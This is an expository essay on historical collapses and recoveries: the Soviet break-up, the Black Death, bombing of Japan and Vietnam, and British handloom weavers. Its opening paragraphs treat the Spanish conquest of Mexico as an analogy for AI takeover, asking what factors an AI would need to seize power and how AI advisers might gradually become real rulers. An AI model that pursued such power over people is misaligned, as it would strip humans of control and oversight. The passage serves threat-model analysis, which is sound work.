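An AI might not need every factor in the table, since Albuquerque managed without an epidemic, but it would have to make up for any it lacked. An epidemic (second row) would be very hard to supply by accident. Smallpox crossed the Atlantic without anyone planning it, whereas an AI would have to create an epidemic or wait for one. It is also uncertain whether an AI would have a base that its enemies could not reach (first row). The Spaniards' ships sailed from such a base, but the computers that run an AI are in buildings that people own and supply with power.

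Motive also matters. Cortés pressed on partly because he faced punishment if he went home. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* lists similar assumptions behind the comparison with AI, including that efforts to align AI with human aims fail and that some AIs expect to grow weaker relative to others. An AI in that position might gamble early, as Cortés did, but one that expected to grow stronger would have reason to wait.

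It is easiest to imagine an AI counterpart to the Spaniards' local allies. Kokotajlo suggests a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the first group wins and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The Tlaxcalans made a similar bargain with the Spanish and benefited for a time. They destroyed their old enemy, kept their own government and won privileges from the Spanish Crown that other towns did not have. But they also became subjects of a king across the ocean, which none of their leaders had expected in 1519.

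## The end of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union collapsed without being defeated by a foreign army. When Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985, it had thousands of nuclear warheads, millions of soldiers and a Communist Party that had ruled without legal opposition for over sixty years. By the end of 1991 it had split into fifteen countries. Its economy had been slowing for decades, but that alone does not seem to explain the break-up, because the economy was still growing when Gorbachev took office and the political breakdown took only about three years.

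### The long slowdown

Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, estimate that Soviet output per person grew by 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s and 0.7 per cent a year in the 1980s. The country kept pace with the United States until the early 1970s and then fell behind. But output per person did not peak until 1989, when Communist governments were already losing power in Eastern Europe.

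The way planners set targets was part of the trouble. A manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so he had reason to hide how much his factory could produce and to avoid risky new methods. These habits mattered less while the country could grow by building factories and moving farm workers into them. Once spare workers ran out, each new machine added less to output, just as a workshop with ten lathes and ten operators gains little from an eleventh lathe.

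William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, blamed the slowdown mainly on this difficulty of replacing workers with machines. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their calculations that changed the results substantially. A later study by Nakamura, which Zhuravskaya and colleagues summarise, found that both the difficulty of replacing workers and weakening productivity growth contributed.

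After the collapse, critics such as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of missing all this. Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*, shows the accusation is mostly wrong. The CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy was already calling the slowdown "a well-known story" in 1966. By the agency's 1990 estimates, growth had fallen from about 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to less than 2 per cent after 1975. Analysts had the direction right, but Moynihan had a better case about levels, because the CIA had to revise some of its figures down. Its estimate of annual growth in the early 1950s fell from 6.8 per cent in 1967 to 4.9 per cent in 1990.

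Slow growth does not usually destroy a state. Cuba lost roughly a third of its output in the early 1990s, when Soviet aid ended, and North Korea suffered a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet both governments survived. The Soviet slowdown gave Gorbachev a reason to attempt reform and left him little money for it, but the break-up also depended on what he and his opponents did next.

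### From reform to dissolution

Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet system, not end it. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* argues that his reforms would most likely never have happened if either of his two predecessors had been younger or healthier.

His government soon lost control of money. Soviet planners had kept cash separate from the balances in firms' bank accounts. Firms used the balances to pay each other, but could draw cash for wages only within limits set by the plan. This kept surplus money out of the shops, where the state fixed prices. From 1988 a new law gave managers more freedom over profits and wages, and small private businesses found ways to turn bank balances into cash. Wages then rose faster than the supply of goods.

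Many Soviet citizens experienced the reforms as shortages. For example, suppose the shops in a town hold 100 roubles' worth of goods and workers have 100 roubles to spend. If total wages rise by 20 roubles and prices stay fixed, the last shoppers in the queue find nothing to buy. The next week everyone comes early and buys more than they need, so the shelves empty even faster.

The government's budget problems made the shortages worse. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which cut the export earnings that paid for imported food and consumer goods. The deficit grew from under 3 per cent of output in 1985 to about 9 per cent in 1988, and the government printed money and borrowed abroad to cover it. The historian Chris Miller, whose work Zhuravskaya and colleagues discuss, argues that Gorbachev knew about China's successful market reforms and tried to follow them, but the defence, energy and farm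 lobbies blocked him. With more money, the government might have been able to buy the lobbies' support.

Meanwhile Gorbachev allowed competitive elections. In 1989 he declined to send troops to save the Communist governments of Eastern Europe, and six of them lost power within about six months. Politicians in the fifteen republics that made up the Soviet Union could see that resistance had become safer. Estonia had already declared in November 1988 that its laws overrode Soviet ones. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. That June the Russian republic, which had about half of the Soviet population, also declared its laws supreme.

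The republics then began to keep the taxes they collected. In early 1991 the central government received well under half the revenue it had planned for. Gorbachev lost this revenue to governments nominally under him, whereas the western Roman emperors had lost theirs to invaders. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius, but Moscow didn't follow this with a full crackdown.

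In August 1991 Gorbachev was about to sign a treaty giving the republics much more power. To stop him, senior officials, including the heads of the army and the KGB (the secret police), put him under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of their republic in June, called on people to resist. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, some army units refused to attack, and the coup failed within three days. In *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, Roberts considers this resistance a key factor in the coup's defeat.

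The plotters of the August 1991 coup had meant to save the union, but they discredited the institutions that held it together. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and Ukraine declared independence on 24 August. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

Economists disagree about how much the oil price mattered. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms in 1992, argued that after Stalin's terror ended, the government had to win loyalty with rising incomes, and that it went bankrupt when oil prices fell. Suesse, another economist cited in Zhuravskaya and colleagues' survey, tested whether oil price changes helped predict Soviet economic performance between 1965 and 1992. He concluded that failed policies and territorial break-up were probably more important. A test on so few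 years can't settle the matter, but his conclusion fits the timing. Oil prices fell five years before the Soviet Union ended, and the central government's revenue collapsed only when the republics stopped paying.

### Why few people saw it coming

*The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, argues that American intelligence predicted the Soviet collapse. By April 1991, CIA analysts were warning of a possible coup. But in 1985 hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to disappear within seven years, and Trachtenberg writes that no one expected it to end the way it did.

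The economist Timur Kuran had published a general explanation for such surprises just before the revolutions in Eastern Europe. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who dislike their government often hide their views while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. This misleads both the government and its opponents, who can't tell how many others agree with them. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the Russian revolution, and the tsar fell within weeks. Kuran said in an interview with Persuasion that we would easily foresee such events if people had their preferences written on their foreheads.

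In Kuran's model, people care about their reputation, which improves when they support a popular side, and about their integrity, which suffers when they hide what they want. Let S be the share of the public that someone expects to support the opposition, and let x be how much he privately wants change, from 0 to 1. He gets f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) from supporting the government and F(S) + N(x) from supporting the opposition. Here f and F are the reputational rewards for joining each side, which grow with its size, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. He changes sides once he would get more from supporting the opposition. The more he wants change, the smaller the opposition can be when he joins it.

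The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out how such choices combine. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before he does. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two protesters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

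If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still protest, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two protesters. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster who measured the average would see almost no difference, but it reduces the number of protesters from 100 to one.

A government facing the second crowd is secure until one person becomes slightly braver. In Leipzig, East Germany, about 5,000 people marched on 25 September 1989. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, when the police held back, and perhaps 300,000 two weeks later. Most of them had probably disliked the government for years, but in October they learned that protest had become safer and that many others agreed with them.

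This theory explains events much better than it predicts them, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. If a government falls, the theory's supporters can say that people had been hiding their discontent, and if it survives, that the discontent lacked a spark. Kuran accepts that revolutions are hard to foresee and thinks that historians exaggerate what people at the time could have known, but a theory that fits every outcome would be little use even for explaining past revolutions.

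Researchers can still test parts of this theory. If people hide their views out of fear, they should reveal them when the danger falls. In March 1989 the party chief of Leningrad, now St Petersburg, ran unopposed for the new Soviet parliament and lost, because more than half of voters crossed out his name in a secret ballot. In a study described by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, Rozenas and Zhukov compared Ukrainian districts that had suffered more and less in Stalin's famine of 1932–33. The districts that suffered most were more loyal to Moscow after the Second World War, when opposition was dangerous, and more hostile in the last Soviet years, when it was safer. This pattern is hard to explain unless fear had been suppressing opposition.

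Other evidence limits how much hidden opinion can explain. In March 1991 about 70 per cent of Ukrainian voters supported keeping a reformed union, and in December more than 90 per cent voted for independence. Both ballots were secret, so many voters must have changed their minds or come to think that independence was possible. Suesse examined whether protests pushed republican leaders towards secession. Places with more protests had more declarations of secession, but when he looked only at the variation in protests due to unusual temperatures, he found no effect on the leaders. The leaders seem to have had their own reasons to secede. Granovetter's model may fit the politicians better than the crowds, because each declaration made the next one less risky.

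### The contraction of the 1990s

The new Russian government freed most prices in January 1992, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, wiping out most people's savings. Russia's official output fell by more than 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998, partly because firms lost suppliers and customers across the new borders. Soviet planners had often given a factory only one supplier for an important part, so factories depended heavily on one another. Suesse found that secession sharply reduced trade between the republics and made their output fall further.

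In *A Normal Country* (2005), Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued that the official figures exaggerate the fall in output. Soviet managers had overstated their output to earn bonuses, while private owners understated theirs to avoid tax. Some of the lost output was also of little use to consumers. If a factory stops making shoes that nobody wants, measured output falls but consumers are no worse off. Electricity use, which is harder to hide, fell by only about a quarter.

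These are good reasons to doubt the official number, but electricity use is an imperfect check. An idle factory still needs light and heat, and power was cheap, so electricity use probably fell less than output did. The true loss may have been between a quarter and two-fifths, which would still be enormous for peacetime.

The rise in deaths is harder to explain away. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from almost 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, probably because of heavy drinking, stress and worse medical care. The 1990 figure was unusually high because Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had raised it from less than 62 in 1984, but the 1994 figure was still about four years lower than before the campaign.

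Estonia recovered sooner. It introduced its own currency in 1992, tied it to the German mark and redirected its trade towards Finland and Sweden. The figures in the table are approximate.

| | Level in 1990 | Low point | Return to the 1990 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian output | 100 | 57 in 1998 | 2007 |
| Estonian output | 100 | 65 in 1994 | About 2003 |
| Russian male life expectancy | 64 years | 58 years in 1994 | 2011 |
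| Estonian male life expectancy | 65 years | 61 years in 1994 | About 2000 |

Besides reforming fast, Estonia had only about 1.5 million people, rich neighbours and a good prospect of joining the European Union, all of which may have helped it recover. Uzbekistan reformed much less, yet its official output fell by less than a fifth, partly because it could sell its cotton and gold abroad. Uzbekistan's statistics are less trustworthy than Estonia's, but its record suggests that the speed of reform doesn't fully explain how these economies fared.

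### What carried over

The Soviet state ended, but its successors inherited much of what it had built. The boundaries between the republics, which had been little more than administrative lines, became international borders. Other governments quickly recognised the fifteen new countries within them, which gave each one juridical statehood. Several of these borders later led to wars, including Russia's wars against Ukraine.

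Many officials also kept their power. The Communist leaders of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan became presidents and ruled for decades. In Moscow, Yeltsin's government took over Soviet ministries along with their buildings and staff. The gas ministry had already become a state company, Gazprom, in 1989. Its head, Viktor Chernomyrdin, had been the Soviet gas minister and became Russia's prime minister in 1992.

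The factories were also still standing, unlike those in a bombed country, but many made goods that few people would buy at market prices. Factory managers often became the owners.

Nuclear weapons needed more deliberate arrangements. When the union ended, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, and Belarus and Kazakhstan had others. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The three countries agreed to give up the weapons, the United States helped pay for their removal, and the last warheads reached Russia in 1996. It was fortunate that the Soviet chain of command outlived the state by several years, because a struggle over the warheads could have been far worse than anything else in the collapse.

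The Soviet Union also left behind many skilled people. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe research by Ivanov, who found that Russian regions with more Soviet research staff later did better in fields such as engineering and information technology. Planners had often placed those researchers there for reasons that no longer applied. Some scientists emigrated, and the space and nuclear industries shrank after losing their generous Cold War funding. But the software industry grew, because Soviet schools and institutes had trained many good mathematicians, who could now sell their work abroad.

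## Recovery from plague and bombing

Russia kept its factories and most of its people after 1991, yet its output took until 2007 to recover. The Black Death and the air raids of the twentieth century caused the physical losses that Russia escaped. The plague killed a large share of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352 but left buildings, tools and fields intact. Bombing flattened whole cities but killed a much smaller share of the inhabitants. Most of the affected places recovered, some within a few years and others only after centuries.

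### How many people the plague killed

The plague reached Europe in October 1347, when ships from Kaffa, a Genoese port in Crimea, docked at Messina in Sicily. Fleas on black rats spread the disease, and about 70 per cent of the people who caught it died, usually within ten days. An outbreak lasted about seven months in a typical city.

No government counted the Black Death's victims, so historians rely on wills, tax rolls, parish records and lists of dead clergy. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) puts the loss at about 40 per cent of Europe's population. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022) quotes a range of 30 to 50 per cent for Europe and the Middle East together. Local figures vary much more. Venice lost about 60 per cent of its people and Milan about 15 per cent. Some local figures are rough. For 49 of their 274 places, Jedwab and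 colleagues had only a chronicler's description or something similar, which they turned into a number by counting "high" mortality as 50 per cent and "decimated" as 80 per cent.

### English wages and the laws against them

With so many workers dead, the survivors could ask for more pay. The English government tried to stop them almost at once. The Ordinance of Labourers of June 1349 required people under sixty who had no land or trade of their own to work for anyone who asked, at the wages usual before the plague. In 1351 Parliament added specific wage limits in the Statute of Labourers, such as five pence a day for mowing hay. Royal justices fined thousands of people in Essex in 1352 alone.

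The law was hard to enforce because landlords had reason to break it. Suppose a landlord's wheat is ripe and each extra reaper would save grain worth eight pence a day. If the law caps wages at three pence a day and he pays five, he still gains three pence a day from each extra reaper. His neighbour must then match that wage or lose his own crop. Many employers hid the extra pay by giving free meals or grain.

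Real wages, meaning what a worker's pay will buy, took longer to rise. Food stayed expensive for most of the next 25 years, so higher pay bought little more than before. Grain prices fell from the mid-1370s while wages held up. By the mid-fifteenth century, an English building labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had in the 1340s. Yearly incomes probably rose by less, since a labourer who earned more each day could afford to work fewer days.

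In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022), a survey of the research, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama conclude that the rise in incomes lasted only in some parts of Europe. They link the plague to the end of serfdom in the west, but in much of eastern Europe lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries. A labor shortage helps workers only if they can leave for better offers, and these lords had the power to stop them. Economists also usually credit the Black Death with reducing inequality, but *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times* warns that this pattern is much less clear in other epidemics.

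### Why the states survived

No major European kingdom ended because of the plague. One reason is that people knew who should replace the dead. Alfonso XI of Castile died of plague in 1350 while besieging Gibraltar, and his son succeeded him. Two archbishops of Canterbury died within a few months in 1349, and the Church appointed another.

These governments also did far less than the Mycenaean palaces, which had fed their own weavers and smiths. Most Europeans lived in villages that grew their own food, so they could still eat even if the government lost many of its clerks. The plague had killed consumers as well as farmers, so there were fewer people to feed from the smaller harvests.

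The plague also struck rival kingdoms at nearly the same time. England and France were in the middle of a long war, but neither could exploit the other's losses, and the fighting eased for several years. In Mexico, by contrast, smallpox mostly spared the invaders. England's Parliament even made some use of the crisis by letting districts put the fines for illegal wages towards their taxes. Jedwab and colleagues' survey includes stronger states among the plague's long-run effects, though two centuries of warfare also pushed rulers to raise more taxes.

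### How European cities regained their people

To study the recovery, Jedwab and colleagues followed 165 cities that held about 60 per cent of western Europe's urban population in 1300. They first checked whether the plague had been deadliest in cities that were already declining or growing unusually fast, and found no sign that it had. A city's death rate was unrelated to its size or access to trade, and much of the variation seems to have been luck. The plague became less deadly as it spread, so cities reached a year after Messina had death rates about 13 percentage points lower than those reached in the first month. It also killed more people in summer.

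A city's population growth between 1300 and 1400 was 8.7 percentage points lower for every extra 10 percentage points of plague mortality. By 1500 the difference had shrunk to 2.8 points, and by 1600 it had disappeared. On average, cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries.

Some cities recovered much faster. Barcelona lost 36 per cent of its people and had recovered by 1355. Lübeck, which lost 30 per cent, recovered by 1360, and Venice by 1375. Births can't explain this, because Barcelona's surviving population would have had to grow by 56 per cent in less than ten years. Jedwab and colleagues find that migrants refilled the cities. Many came from poorer farmland, where some villages emptied completely. The cities therefore make Europe as a whole seem to have recovered faster than it did.

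Migrants preferred places with good trade. Coastal cities had recovered about a third faster than inland ones by 1400. Members of the Hanseatic League, a trading network of northern towns that included Lübeck, had recovered about three-quarters of their relative loss by then. Cities with poor farmland and no port, river or major road junction tended to stagnate, and some never recovered. Siena, an inland hill town, had perhaps 50,000 people before the plague and did not reach that number again until the twentieth century, although Florence's conquest in the 1550s also held it back. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that even Venice and Cologne would have fallen far in the ranking of European cities without their advantages.

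In the sixteenth century, recovery was also slower around cities whose land suited grazing. High wages had probably encouraged landlords there to replace crops with sheep, which need fewer workers.

These results come from comparing cities with one another, so they don't show how Europe would have developed without the plague. The population figures are estimates, mostly one per century, and the last ones before the plague are for 1300. The estimated losses between 1300 and 1400 therefore include deaths from the famine of 1315–1317 and from later outbreaks of plague, but the main results hold when the researchers allow for both.

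### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed about 2.2 million buildings, almost half of those in the cities, and killed about 300,000 people. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least 80,000. Some cities lost half of their population, counting people who fled.

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used this destruction to test whether a temporary disaster can permanently change where people live. It compared 303 cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. About 80 per cent were virtually untouched, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Sapporo was too far north for most bombers, and the Americans largely spared Niigata because they were keeping it as a possible atomic bomb target.

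City populations changed for many reasons during the war, so Davis and Weinstein isolated the part of each city's growth or decline between 1940 and 1947 that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. They then measured how much of that change later reversed. The typical bombed city had regained its former share of the population by 1960. When they also allowed for each city's growth rate before the war, the typical city had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

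Government spending on reconstruction explains little of this. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. In a later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that a bombed city typically also regained its share of the country's manufacturing.

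The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the people missing from the bombed cities were still alive. In cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1 per cent of the population, so much of the recovery was refugees going home. Davis and Weinstein reply that this can't explain Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed about 21 per cent of the inhabitants and survivors faced discrimination. Hiroshima still returned to its pre-war growth path, though more slowly than most cities. That is a good answer, but it rests largely on one city. Their main study also measures population, not income, so a city could have regained its size while its people were poorer than they would have been without the war.

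### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Japan was already industrial when it was bombed, but Vietnam was one of the poorest countries in the world. Economists had reason to expect lasting damage there because bombing could push a poor country into a poverty trap. For example, a family that earns 100 and needs 90 to live can save 10 to replace worn-out tools. If bombing cuts its income to 90, it can't save anything, so its remaining tools wear out and it becomes even poorer.

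*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) tested for such traps in 584 districts, using American military records of the bombs, missiles and rockets that fell on each between 1965 and 1975. A tenth of the districts received about 70 per cent of the total. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

American commanders didn't choose targets at random, so poor districts might have received more bombs because they were remote. Miguel and Roland therefore compared districts by their distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam that foreign diplomats had drawn in 1954. The heaviest bombing was near this border. If bombing caused lasting poverty, districts near it should still have been poorer decades later, after allowing for differences such as soil and altitude.

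They found no robust sign of this. Around 2000, heavily bombed districts were not poorer, less literate, less electrified or less densely populated than others, and consumption in heavily bombed provinces was similar to that in other provinces. The heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s and then grown faster.

The exact estimates in the 2011 paper are no longer reliable. In *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*, Miguel and Roland explain that they converted the locations of districts and provinces incorrectly, and provide new tables. The error matters because their main test depends on each district's distance from the border.

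Even a perfect comparison of districts would not measure harm to the whole country. If the government taxed lightly bombed districts to rebuild the others, the two groups would end up alike, but both would be poorer than they would have been without the war. Something like this probably happened, since by 1985 the more heavily bombed provinces were receiving about 50 per cent more state investment per person than the rest. In 2005 income per person was about 3,300 dollars in Vietnam and 8,700 in Thailand. Miguel and Roland think the war may explain part of this gap, though Vietnam's central planning must also explain some of it.

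District averages can also hide lasting changes in people's lives. *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Ha, 2026) finds that wartime bombing still influenced the jobs post-war generations held in 2018. In neighbouring Laos, unexploded cluster bombs have kept farmland dangerous for decades.

### What a standard growth model predicts

Miguel and Roland compare their results with the Solow model, the standard economic model of growth. A common version of it is:

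output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Capital here means buildings, machines and other equipment. With these exponents, a 1 per cent loss of capital reduces output by about a third of 1 per cent, while a 1 per cent loss of workers reduces it by about two-thirds of 1 per cent. If bombing destroys half of the capital, output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or 79 per cent of its earlier level. If a plague kills 40 per cent of the workers, output falls to 0.6^(2/3), or 71 per cent. Because only 60 per cent of the workers remain, output per worker rises to 0.711 / 0.6, or about 119 per cent of its earlier level.

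| What the society loses | Total output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its capital | Falls by 21% | Falls by 21% |
| 40% of its workers | Falls by 29% | Rises by 19% |
| 40% of both | Falls by 40% | Does not change |

The model also predicts how fast an economy recovers. Suppose that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, the population grows by 1 per cent and technical progress adds 2 per cent. An economy with 100 units of capital must invest 8 units a year to stay on its normal growth path. If bombing destroys half of the capital, income falls to 79 per cent of its previous level. People still invest the same share of their income, so investment falls to 6.3 units. Only 4 units are needed to keep the remaining 50 units of capital growing at the normal rate, and the other 2.3 let the economy catch up.

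The extra growth shrinks as the economy approaches its old path. Near that path, the gap closes by about 5.3 per cent a year (2/3 × 8 per cent), so half of it is gone in about 13 years (ln 2 / 0.053). This is an approximation. For a loss of half the capital, the exact calculation gives about 12 years.

The model's predictions don't fit either disaster very closely. After repeated outbreaks, England's population in 1450 was perhaps 60 per cent below its level before the plague. The model predicts that this would raise output per worker and wages by about 36 per cent, but daily wages roughly doubled. Land probably explains much of the difference. It mattered more to a medieval farmer than machines do to a modern worker, and the survivors could abandon the worst fields. Land also doesn't wear out. In the model, the gain from having more capital per worker fades as buildings and tools decay,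 but English labourers kept much of their wage gain until the population grew again.

Japan's output fell much further than the model predicts. Losing about a quarter of the country's physical wealth in the war should have cut output by only 9 per cent, but output in 1946 was roughly half its wartime peak. Japanese factories had depended on imported fuel and raw materials, which the American blockade had cut off, and many had been making weapons that were no longer needed. Output per person was back to its pre-war level by the mid-1950s, helped by American aid and by American orders for the Korean War. Much of Japan's capital had been idle rather than destroyed, and putting it back to use was faster than rebuilding it would have been.

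### What has to survive

The model's assumptions include continued outside trade and the survival of knowledge, with technical progress continuing at 2 per cent a year despite the destruction. That was reasonable for Japan, whose engineers mostly survived. In Vietnam, teachers and pupils scattered into small groups to avoid the bombs and continued their lessons. Even the Black Death left most crafts with enough masters to train apprentices. In post-Roman Britain, by contrast, potters lost their customers, and the use of the potter's wheel then died out.

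The surviving capital also has to stay usable with fewer people. English fields could lie unused for years and still grow wheat, but Egyptian farming depended on canals and dykes that needed constant work. The historian Stuart Borsch argues that this irrigation system decayed after the Black Death because too few villagers were left to maintain it, and that the survivors therefore did not gain as English labourers did. Other economic historians have found that wages also rose in Egypt, so the contrast may be smaller than he thinks.

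Employers must also still need workers. English labourers became better paid because landlords couldn't harvest without them. Their scarcity would not have raised their pay if labour had lost its value.

Institutions may matter most. The model assumes that people go on saving, investing and trading at the same rate as before. They will do so only if they expect to keep what they build and trust others to pay them. Russia in the 1990s shows how much output depends on these expectations. It lost few workers and little capital, so the model predicts almost no fall in output, but output may have fallen by a quarter or more. Vietnam had suffered far more physical destruction, but its government could still raise money and send workers to rebuild roads and clear mines.

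Miguel and Roland warn that places where the state has collapsed, such as Somalia, rarely have the records needed to measure a recovery. The studies of bombing are therefore better evidence about countries with working governments than about countries in general, and they may make rapid recovery look more common than it is.

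## Britain's Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand production to machines and factories. It began in Britain, and historians usually date its first phase from the 1760s to the 1830s. After the Black Death, English labourers had earned more because landlords couldn't harvest without them. During the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, textile manufacturers had machines that could do the work of many spinners and weavers, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their trades. Yet the economy as a whole changed slowly, and the political order survived.

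### Slow growth for the nation

Economists once thought British growth had accelerated quickly. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per worker grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, which would have raised it by nearly half in thirty years. Later estimates were much lower. Those that Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published in 1992 imply growth of 0.38 per cent a year between 1780 and 1830. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses a fuller set of annual estimates, produced by Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors in 2015, and puts growth at 0.31 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, or about a tenth over the thirty years. Growth then tripled to 0.92 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860.

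Growth was slow partly because machines had transformed only a few industries. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 per cent of workers. If a tenth of an economy raises its output per worker by 3 per cent a year and the rest doesn't improve, national output per worker grows by only about 0.3 per cent a year, which is close to Britain's actual rate.

Steam power also spread slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the early engines burned a lot of coal, and the price of steam power fell very gradually. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after Watt's patent.

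Even slow growth was an achievement, because Britain's population grew three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as in the previous seventy years. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries such an increase would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Instead they rose by about 12 per cent.

### The hand spinners

Before the 1770s, women and children across Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home. The work was poorly paid but flexible, and it brought in money in winter, when farms needed fewer workers. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, worked as spinners around 1770, and only agriculture employed more.

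James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, let one worker spin several threads at once. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which a water wheel could drive. As inventors improved these machines, output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and by the late 1780s many cotton hand spinners were losing work. Wool and flax followed, and by the 1830s factories had taken over spinning almost completely.

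Spinners and their families smashed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed taxing them. Parliament held an inquiry into distress in Lancashire that year but took no action, according to Humphries and Schneider. Factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice as much as hand spinners usually had, but there were far fewer of them, and few hand spinners lived near a factory. By 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the textile factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

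Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relied on what people wrote at the time. In the 1830s a government commission asked parishes about their poor. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14 per cent reported no work for women and 34 per cent reported little or irregular work. Schneider also traced places that the farming writer Arthur Young described around 1770. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning then, and only one was short of work for women. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

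This is good evidence that women lost work, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the spinning machines caused. Arable farms also needed fewer workers in these decades, partly because of threshing machines. A 1797 survey found only a handful of places with little work for women, although cotton spinning had largely moved into factories by then. That survey covered fewer places, and wartime demand may have hidden some of the damage. Even so, it suggests that the worst unemployment came later, when factories took over wool and farm work was also scarce.

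### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first made weavers richer. Factories produced so much cheap yarn that cloth merchants competed for people to weave it. Around 1770, a cotton weaver earned about 70 per cent as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817, he earned about a third more than the labourer, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017). His weekly pay rose from about 6 shillings in 1770 to 23 shillings in 1805.

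Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, patented a power loom in 1785. He spent about £30,000 on his looms but never made a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport built the first commercially successful design, which he patented in 1802. Its shuttle crossed the cloth 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employ women, who earned less than male weavers. Another new machine stiffened the yarn before weaving, so one woman with an assistant could run two looms.

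Allen argues that the weavers' high pay made this slow loom worth using. In his cost model, handweaving a piece of standard cotton cloth cost 300 pence during the boom, and Horrocks's loom could beat that at 33 shuttle crossings a minute. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the cloth would have cost 245 pence. A power loom would then have needed about 70 crossings a minute to compete, a speed that no design reached until about 1820. On this argument, the boom helped end the weavers' trade by making it profitable to replace them more than fifteen years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

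The history of Ireland's linen industry supports his theory. Manufacturers in Ulster could have used power looms with small changes, but in the 1840s their weavers still worked by hand because labour was so cheap. Wages rose after the Great Famine, and manufacturers then adopted power looms.

Allen's similar explanation for spinning, that high spinning wages prompted Hargreaves and Arkwright to invent their machines, is weaker. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, checked this against account books and other records and found that spinners' pay was low and had not risen much before the jenny. Low pay did not protect English spinners from the machines, though it may have protected Irish weavers for a time.

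The table shows how power looms replaced handlooms in Britain's cotton industry. Most of the figures are estimates.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | None | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
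| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

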